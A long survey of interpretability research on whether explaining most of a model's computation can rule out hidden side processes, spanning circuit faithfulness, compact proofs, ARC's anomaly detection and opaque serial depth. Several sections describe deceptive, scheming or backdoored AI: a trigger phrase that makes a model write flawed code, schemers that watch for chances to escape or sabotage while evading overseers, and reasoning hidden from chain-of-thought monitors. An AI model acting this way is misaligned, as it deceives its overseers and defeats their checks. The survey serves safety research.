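The small circuits may not show what the sparse models do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the basic result on three language tasks, although the advantage of sparse models was less consistent on one. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons or single channels) that was right more than 95 percent of the time. A sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for something the model presumably never learned to do.

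In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right word an average probability of 81 percent. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they relied on the shortcut instead of the model's method.

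Drori replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas OpenAI used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI's circuits than against small circuits in general. In a comment under the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests that the failures occur because a search in a large network can remove important nodes whose effects cancel, and so produce almost any result with a few nodes. The researcher recommends removing random or adversarial subsets instead, as parameter decomposition does.

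Sparsity also makes it easier to study single weights without choosing a task first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining a weight does not tie it to a single task.

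## What can be proved about the remainder

The adversary in Bushnaq and colleagues' work found very damaging removals, but a longer search might have found worse ones. Completeness tests on sampled sets of heads can also miss worse cases, as can any test on sampled inputs. A proof covers every case, including those nobody has tried.

A sample can still support a strong statement. If a network has 16.8 million possible inputs and answers 10,000 randomly chosen ones correctly, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.03 percent of all inputs, or about 5,000. But those 5,000 could include every input with a particular trigger, and the figure holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Testing all 16.8 million would find every failure. Nobody can do this for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different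 ten-token prompts, so a guarantee would have to come from reasoning about the model's weights.

### Proving how often a small model is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a task small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP blocks and 8,320 weights. There are $64^4$, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models get 99.92 percent of them right on average.

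The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the input 10, 25, 40, 38, the head therefore gives 40 about 12 times as much attention as 38 and almost none to the other two.

A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a calculation $C$ on the model's weights, and the other is a mathematical argument that, for any model $M$ with this design, the result can't exceed the true accuracy:

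$$C(M) \le \Pr_x\big[M(x) = \max(x)\big]$$

The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. The longest version simply runs the model on every input.

A shorter version uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the head's output more than the worst of them would alone. If the model is right on (10, 10, 40, 38) and on (25, 25, 40, 38), it must also be right on (10, 25, 40, 38). So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each.

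Even shorter proofs involve only two numbers at a time. They rely on the full explanation, including the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last.

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
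| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for related terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the model makes the proof millions of times shorter, but the bound gets looser. A bound of 95.3 percent allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, compared with about 5,000 for a random sample of 10,000 that contains no errors. Unlike the sampling estimate, the proof is certain, and it also tests the explanation. Among proofs of similar length that used the same simplification of the attention scores, the bounds were tighter for models that the simplification fitted better.

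### Why small unexplained terms spoil a proof

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", meaning that it gives the unexplained parts of the model the most harmful values possible. Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead uses the least harmful constant.

A proof that takes the worst case for each part of a model separately can fail even when the model is always right. For example, two parts of a model might affect how far the right answer leads the runner-up. On some inputs, part A adds 10 to the lead and part B subtracts 9. On all others, A adds nothing and B adds 1. The lead is always 1, so the model is always right, but the proof guarantees a lead of only 0 − 9 = −9 and can't certify any answer. The correction in the table moves the predictable portion of B's effect into A before taking the worst cases, which raises the guaranteed lead to 1. In the real models, this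 doubled the proved accuracy.

The correction works only where researchers know how the parts vary together. The attention scores come mostly from a single rank-one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, and the remainder is tiny. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors would combine in the worst way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying out the matrices would give the actual error, but the explanation was supposed to avoid that long calculation.

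Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up across layers. A loose bound may just mean that nobody has found a short proof that the noise is harmless, so it is weak evidence that the remainder does anything important.

They also count the "unexplained dimensions", the free values still needed to describe the model's behaviour once the explanation is accepted. Treating the model as a black box leaves about a billion, one for each of 64 logits on each of 16.8 million inputs. The shortest proofs leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000. Since the model has only 8,320 weights, even these explanations are not much more compact than the weights.

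The work covers one-layer models without MLP blocks or layer normalisation. Two works on compact proofs that followed this one are cited in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability research. It treats compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it.

### Circuits with guarantees

Software for verifying neural networks can prove that an output stays within set limits for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to circuits. They feed the same image $z$ into the full network $G$ and into a copy in which only the circuit $C$ is working. The verifier then has to prove that

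$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region,}$$

where $f_C$ and $f_G$ are the two outputs and $\delta$ is a chosen tolerance.

They tested this on small image classifiers, mostly from a yearly competition for verification software. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the circuits only on sampled images:

| Image set | Sampled circuits that held across the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified |
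|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters |

All the certified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger. But finding one for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a sampled circuit.

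Another of their certificates limits how much the remainder can affect the output. The circuit processes a fixed image, while the rest of the network may take any activations it could have on any image in the region. If the verifier succeeds, no such change in the remainder can move the output more than $\delta$ from its normal value. Circuits the researchers found using zeros or averages as replacement values passed this test only 33 to 63 percent of the time.

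This is an upper bound on the remainder's influence, and it doesn't depend on one choice of replacement value. But the bound holds only within the region, so it doesn't cover inputs outside it, such as an image with a sticker that acts as a trigger. It also doesn't limit how much the remainder computes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses "certified" in a different sense, to mean that the list of components would stay the same after a few changes to the set of examples. The method repeats the search 1,000 times, deleting examples at random each time, and keeps only the components that the search selects consistently. In the default setting for images, the search must select a component in more than 95 percent of runs. This guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the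 list would stay the same if one example were added, removed or replaced. Larger sets of examples allowed guarantees against up to 59 changes.

Because the method treats the search as a black box, it works on larger models, including GPT-2 small. On IOI, the certified circuit had 12.9 percent of the connections, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary one, and both got every answer right. In an image classifier, certified circuits averaged 95 percent accuracy, compared with 78 percent for the full model. However, each circuit covered one class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit biased towards its own class would also score well. The certificate shows that the search reliably selects or omits a component, but it doesn't show what the omitted components do.

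### Which searches are feasible

Whether anyone can find a minimal circuit depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four meanings with a network of six units and two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are on. Unit 1 copies $x_2$, units 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$, units 4 and 5 are both on when the two bits differ, and unit 6 is always off. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$.

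| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | Units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | Unit 1 |

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many such searches for networks made of MLP layers. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is intractable in general, even for a single input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Many of the problems remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so the search may be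 easier in a particular trained network.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is feasible if testing each circuit is feasible. The researcher puts the components in any order and searches for a point where deleting one more from the front breaks the circuit. Such a point must exist because the circuit works with all its components and fails with none. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million components. The resulting circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it, but the others may be superfluous. Hadad and colleagues' method for finding locally minimal circuits can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of components.

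Ordinary circuit tests give only an upper bound on $t$, the smallest number of units that could do the task. Blocking sets also give a lower bound. A blocking set is a group of components such that every working circuit includes at least one of them. If there are three blocking sets and no two share a component, every working circuit needs at least three components. In some runs the two bounds met, which gives the exact value of $t$ for that region and tolerance. Knowing $t$ exactly doesn't reduce the upper bound on $s$, the number of units doing off-task work.

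The method finds the smallest circuit only if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Ordinary ablation tests can violate this condition, since adding only one of two components that cancel each other out ruins the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that certifying both the inputs and the replacement values satisfies the condition if the certificate covers a wide enough range of activations.

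### Scoring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to bound every interaction between parts of a network, including accidental ones, and proving that something has no structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it.

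ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using "heuristic explanations" instead of proofs. These give a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But newly discovered structure can overturn an estimate, so this approach offers no guarantee against a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

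ARC scores an explanation by adding the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once someone has it. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing on a given side has a surprise of one bit.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs and two halves that feed a final OR gate. It outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs, which would be as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads:

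| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so noticing the gate lowers the surprise to $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 0.415 bits, per input. The full explanation takes 23 bits because it requires checking 15 places where NOT gates match or differ, seven pairs of AND and OR gates, and the final gate. The full explanation leaves nothing to explain, since either a statement or its negation is always true.

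Like the percentages of loss recovered in causal scrubbing, these totals are not shares of the computation.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) defines full understanding of a model as a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The smallest network it discusses has 10 weights and picks out the smaller of two numbers. By analysing the weights, ARC predicted that the network would make about one error in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, 22 of which came from two pairs of coefficients being almost exactly equal. ARC thinks this plausibly counts as full understanding.

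ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. The researchers worked out what 5 of the larger network's 16 neurons do and used what they learned to design a more accurate network by hand. They still couldn't calculate the original network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could estimate it by sampling.

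### Predicting rare behaviour from the weights

Matching sampling has since become ARC's main goal because, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), sampling is hopeless for very rare events. If a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total.

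ARC wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs. From this sample, we would normally infer that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate that started with an average of 0 would count those hundred cases but otherwise stay the same, unless there was a structural reason to change it. ARC's aim is to avoid trusting a model merely because it behaved well when tested.

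ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported progress on this in May 2026. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes estimated the average output as accurately as sampling did, using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases, it also estimated probabilities 100 times too small to detect by sampling with a similar amount of arithmetic, with an error of under 30 percent. But these networks had random weights. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track, and ARC expects that extending the method to trained networks will be much harder.

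Cryptographic results also limit how far inspecting a finished network can rule out a deliberately hidden function. ARC therefore plans to follow training and record the network's structure as it forms. This plan works only if finding explanations is not much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts the chance that this condition holds below 50 percent. He gives about a 10 percent chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

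### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

Such explanations could be used for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether a model produced an output for the usual reason. This would not require accounting for the whole remainder. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts observations of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the observations show the diamond because it is there. If someone tampered with the sensors, the model might predict the same observations for a different reason. A detector with an explanation of the normal case would flag this prediction.

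Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu of ARC, and they discussed how the method might warn of a "treacherous turn", in which an apparently cooperative model starts acting against its overseers. The method would be useful only if the unusual mechanism affected the output being examined.

Michael Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026, as a personal view, that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studied why models perform well.

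## Why the size of the remainder matters for hidden side processes

Measurements like the ones described so far could support an argument that a model has no hidden side process:

1. A side process needs computation.
2. Researchers can assign most of the model's computation to its task.
3. The computation left over is too small for a side process that matters.
4. Therefore, the model has no side process that matters.

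This argument is a weaker version of a hope that Elhage and colleagues described in their 2022 work on superposition. If researchers could list every feature in a model and check each one, they would in a sense cover everything the network does, including dangers nobody had thought of. Without superposition, each neuron could stand for one feature, and listing the neurons would be enough. For real networks, researchers have tried to build such a list with dictionaries of learned features. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether a network's representations reduce to features at all. The argument above doesn't need a complete list, as long as the gaps are too small to matter.

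The gaps are currently large, as the reconstruction errors of feature dictionaries show. But the argument also has problems that better tools wouldn't solve.

### Small, dormant and shared processes

Even a small remainder can contain a lot of computation. In the second half of Llama3-8B, about 1.5 percent of the neurons are enough for arithmetic. Someone could explain the other 98.5 percent and still miss most of what those layers do to subtract 68 from 226.

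A harmful process could be much smaller than the remainder. Suppose a model writes secure code until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then writes code with a security flaw. This requires some computation to detect the phrase and some to change the model's behaviour. The rest can come from abilities the model uses for ordinary work, since avoiding security flaws requires most of the abilities needed to create them. The computation that serves only the side process might take just a few neurons.

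Most of this process would also be inactive during testing. The detector has to run on every prompt, but its output may be zero whenever the phrase is absent, which makes it look like an idle neuron. Averages over test prompts won't reveal it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) takes three published circuits, including the one for IOI, and examines the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's. Checking these worst cases can expose behaviour that an average hides, but only if the inputs include the trigger.

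The argument also depends on an unwanted aim belonging to some identifiable part of the network. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions this. Interpretability research describes algorithms, whereas deception involves beliefs and intentions, and nobody has worked out how the two connect. The post predicts that even much better interpretability would not be enough to build a reliable detector. In a comment on the post, one of its authors considers the possibility that an intention belongs to the model as a whole and not to any part or circuit. In that case, dividing the network into shares could not isolate the intention.

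A model might deceive people without thinking about deceiving them. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a model that could recognise that its actions mislead people but never considers whether they do. The deception comes from the system as a whole, so there may be no extra reasoning for researchers to find.

### When a hidden aim produces the right answer

A different problem arises if a model does its task well because of a hidden aim. Suppose a model has the aim of being used by many people, and it works out that 226 – 68 is 158 because it has inferred that people will use it only if its answers are correct. This reasoning about users is part of what causes the right answer. If researchers zero the components that do this reasoning, the model may no longer calculate the answer and its score may fall, which would lead them to count those components as serving the task.

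That assignment is correct but incomplete. The reasoning does serve the task, but it is also a side process because it is directed at something other than subtraction. Researchers could account for every component in such a model, leaving no remainder, and still not rule out a hidden aim.

Replacing the components with their averages could instead place the reasoning in the remainder. Averaging preserves a conclusion that is the same on every test prompt, such as "answer correctly", so the model answers as well as before. The same hidden aim can therefore be counted as part of the task computation or as part of the remainder, depending on the replacement value.

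### Can the smallest circuit contain an unwanted optimiser?

A constant can replace this reasoning, which suggests that it is wasteful. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could ever include such reasoning. "Circuit" here has its computer-science meaning, a program built from logic gates. A "daemon" is a system that pursues its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so helps it. Such a system might predict well during training and then, under other conditions, give false predictions that serve its goals.

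Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit for a problem contains no daemon. If a daemon uses complicated reasoning to conclude that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from that conclusion. The smaller circuit also could not decide otherwise later.

This is hard to prove because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and solving some problems may require one. For example, a circuit that predicts a scheming opponent's moves may have to simulate the opponent. The daemon's reasoning could also be cryptographically scrambled together with the useful work. A smaller circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could find it from the scrambled one.

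The intuition also covers only one kind of unwanted goal. Christiano distinguishes "downstream" daemons, whose goals are things that good performance leads to, such as survival, from "upstream" daemons, whose goals lead to good performance. In evolution, for example, people who like tasty food and make friends have tended to leave more descendants without reasoning about descendants. Pursuing these upstream goals directly can take less computation than working out how to leave the most descendants, so a minimal circuit might well pursue upstream goals too. Christiano thought upstream daemons were more likely but easier to deal with, because testing a wider range of situations could reveal them, whereas a downstream daemon would look for the first chance to act without its overseers noticing.

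Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, offered a counterexample based on two assumptions. The first is that for some set of tasks, such as classifying images according to examples supplied with each task, the smallest circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it. The second is that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks. Hubinger then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. Scoring well on the combined task is the same as scoring well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. This minimal circuit therefore sometimes behaves deceptively, which is possible because the policy it finds doesn't have to be minimal.

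One commenter doubted that a minimal circuit would search at all, arguing that if removing waste eliminates reasoning about deception, it should also eliminate the search and leave only the result. Hubinger answered that storing results takes too many gates when there are many tasks. For instance, if each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a learning procedure took a million, learning would take fewer gates for any set of more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter still expected a combination of good shortcuts to beat a general search. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception and would work equally well for any other behaviour. How convincing the proof is therefore depends entirely on the two assumptions.

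A later commenter on Christiano's post called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer, but did not give up on penalising computation. The outer circuit might be made to use the same economical kind of search that produced it, if the people who evaluate its work understand why that is safer. It is unclear whether this could work.

This exchange matters for measured shares because even a minimal circuit, in which every gate is necessary for the task, could contain an unwanted optimiser. Proving that a circuit is minimal would therefore not prove that it is safe.

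### The cost of scheming during training

Ordinary training doesn't look for minimal circuits, though it may still discourage wasted computation. Carlsmith examines this possibility in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, in that report, is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It has to do reasoning that an honest model can skip:

- It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal.
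- It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, even though people may be setting traps for it.
- If it also undermines its overseers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden flaws in code, it has to plan this and avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation deciding to play along would take in a model with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model doesn't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation (10 of 10,000 steps). The other two kinds of reasoning, checking for opportunities and active sabotage, would add to this. Checking could take a lot of computation under close surveillance, and sabotage could take even more.

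Schemers may also have an advantage, because their goals can be very simple. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to do well in training, while an honest model needs a more specific one. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001 percent) of the weights in a trillion-weight model. Saving 0.1 percent of the computation seems more valuable than saving 0.0001 percent of the weights, so Carlsmith's best guess is that the burden of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of its simpler goal. However, these percentages are shares of different things, and Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

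The hidden reasoning could also take less than 0.1 percent of the model's computation. A model might do it in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of working it out again each time. And training may not be sensitive enough to respond to so little extra computation. Carlsmith thinks that the effects of both the extra computation and the advantage could easily be negligible compared with those of choices such as when to stop training. There is some evidence that training can leave surplus computation in place. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on planning ahead, for example, the model computed sines that it mostly didn't use. Those sines were occasionally useful, though, so keeping them had some benefit.

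Developers could make scheming harder by giving models less time or computation, or by making them plan in readable text. But these limits could also make the models less capable.

This speed argument is a reason to think that training will produce fewer schemers, but it gives little support to the argument from a small remainder. If deciding to scheme takes 0.1 percent of the computation, a tool that correctly assigned 99 percent to the task would still leave 1 percent, ten times what the decision needs. A more elaborate scheme would be easier to detect by its size, but training would also be more likely to eliminate it.

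### A limit on reasoning that the text does not show

The design of a transformer limits how long a chain of hidden reasoning can be, whatever the reasoning is about. Information moves up through the layers, and each layer can use the internal states of earlier tokens only from the layers below it. To feed a result from the last layer back into the first, the model has to write a token. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

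Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a number. They treat a whole run of the model as one large circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They then mark the points that people can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The depth of the function $f$ that connects these points is

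$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The opaque serial depth is the largest such value anywhere in the run. Without the size limit, a gigantic table of stored answers would make every function look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound.

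Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight, apply the nonlinear function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply the nonlinear function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Depth limits how many operations can follow one another, but it is a poor measure of how many happen at the same time. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two additions can happen at once and a third combines their results. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up. So if both hidden layers had 1,024 neurons instead of four, the number of weights between them would grow by a factor of 65,536, while the total depth would rise only from 9 to 25.

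For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper bounds on depth range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These values are for the longest text each model can handle, but doubling the text length adds only 20 to the largest model's bound.

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, propose a rule that people can apply before a model is trained. A point counts if the model first learned to produce text there by imitating human writing (or code, images and similar material), if nobody has added new kinds of output, and if nobody has altered the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of $d$ dimensions and a text of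 $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

A model with 100 layers and 8,192 dimensions, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. These figures aren't comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the two papers allow different basic operations.

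No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure, and the researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Other designs could go much further. An earlier version from Redwood Research works through many of them, including these:

| Change to the model | Effect on depth |
|---|---|
| Further training that makes its chain of thought hard to read | None |
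| Mamba, a design that carries a hidden state from token to token | Moderate increase |
| Running all the layers $k$ times for each token | $k$ times as deep |
| 1,000 reasoning steps that pass on internal states instead of tokens | 1,000 times as deep |

The last change would take the example model from 8,600 to 8.6 million. After people raised concerns about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, the company's chief scientist announced that the depth of its frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but they think greater depth may have contributed, since Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors within that limit.

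Unlike a measured share, this limit doesn't require explaining what the network's components do, but it is fairly loose. If one step of reasoning took a whole layer, the 100-layer model would still have room for Carlsmith's ten-step decision before every token. A side process could also run alongside the task without lengthening the longest chain. It could continue from one token to the next if the text carries its intermediate results in a form that readers don't recognise. The measure wouldn't register this, as the first row of the table shows. Models can also do useful computation that their text does not show, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*.

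Depth can also mislead in the other direction. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the unusually high value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, because the value comes from long sequences of operations that involve very little computation. The limit is most useful for ruling out long plans that never appear in the text, and it can't rule out short ones.

### How much understanding would be enough

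Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that no foreseeable version of interpretability tools will show with high confidence that a very capable model isn't deceptive. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to believe the opposite. One difficulty is that researchers have no independent record of what a network is doing, so they can't easily tell how much they have missed. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but can't be sure. If they do, that would help the argument from a small remainder.

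Nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model would be enough to show that it contains no deceptive circuit. A sufficiently capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that interpretability tools give misleading results. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned, and recommends using it alongside other safeguards, such as reading the model's chain of thought and setting traps for it.

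One reader suggested that if researchers understand 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part. This would remove any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1 percent, and the reduced model might still be good enough to do research, including research on the part left out.

This reply is clever because it removes the remainder instead of arguing that the remainder is harmless. Another reader agreed in principle but, citing causal scrubbing, objected that existing explanations cover only about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models they address. Even that range may be too high, because the share of loss an explanation recovers isn't the share of computation it accounts for. Leaving out parts of a model can also make it perform worse, as it did in Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, and researchers don't understand all of the subcomponents kept in that model.

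Nanda responded that researchers usually "understand" a component less fully than the proposal requires. A learned feature may not match its label exactly, and its exact activation strength can carry information that nobody has interpreted. A network running only its labelled features could therefore still run a side process. Many simple rules that each make sense might also combine into something unexpected. Nanda still thought the idea could plausibly help if someone made it practical. By December 2025, according to a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that it could test on specific safety problems.

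A smaller remainder is still useful because it narrows the search. If researchers knew that 990,000 of a model's million neurons had no second function, they could concentrate on the other 10,000, recording their activity on unusual prompts and ablating them in groups. Establishing that would be very hard, but even partial knowledge of what a model normally computes can make something out of place easier to notice. In a comment on Nanda's post, Carvalho gives the example that a model writing a cake recipe shouldn't be reasoning about complex bioengineering. Signs of such reasoning would be suspicious no matter how little of the model's computation it used.

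## Reading off-task content directly

Detecting that a model is processing information about bioengineering while it writes a cake recipe requires a way to read its internal computation, not just its output. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the model's activations into a guess about, for example, whether the text concerns cats. Researchers fit the probe on examples where they know the right answer.

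Finding a topic this way proves little, because the topic may have been in the prompt. In 2024, writers on AI safety proposed looking instead for content that takes work to produce.

### Probing for work nobody asked for

One of these proposals uses the knapsack problem, in which the solver has to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Judging the items one at a time doesn't work. Suppose the limit is 10, item A weighs 6 and is worth 30, and items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 20. A has the most value for its weight, but the best choice is B and C, which are worth 40 together.

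The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a language model to solve knapsack problems with about ten items.
2. Train a probe to read the solution from the model's activations.
3. Train the model to refuse such problems.
4. Check whether the probe still finds the solution when the model refuses.

If it does, the refusal training changed what the model writes without removing the computation. A weighted sum can't solve knapsack problems by itself, so the model must have computed nearly all of the solution. Ablating the components that solve the problem would presumably leave the refusal unchanged, and a subtraction method would count them in the remainder.

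One objection is that the probe might supply the last step of a solution that the model had almost finished, but this hardly weakens the conclusion. A more serious objection is that the model might only compute something that correlates with the solution, such as each item's ratio of value to weight. The test problems should therefore include many like the one above, where simple rules fail.

The argument holds even if the probe doesn't match what the model represents. Suppose a probe could reliably give the remainder when the smaller prime factor of a huge number is divided by 3. The model may never have represented that remainder, but it must have done much of the work of factoring the number. However, this reasoning applies only to problems that are hard to solve, and researchers have to know which problem to look for. People who discussed the proposal predicted that the probe would keep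 working after the refusal training.

### Writing one thing while representing another

Researchers can also tell a model to think about something irrelevant to its task, so that they know what to look for. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey found a direction for the word by recording the activations just before a model responded to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations matched this direction while the model wrote the sentence.

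In Claude Opus 4.1, the match was clearly stronger than for other words, at least in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. When the model was told *not* to think about the word, the match was weaker but still above the baseline. The basic result held in every model tested, and promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to think about it.

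Someone who scored only the copied sentence would have no reason to suspect this. But Lindsey's measurement can detect only words for which someone has already made a direction.

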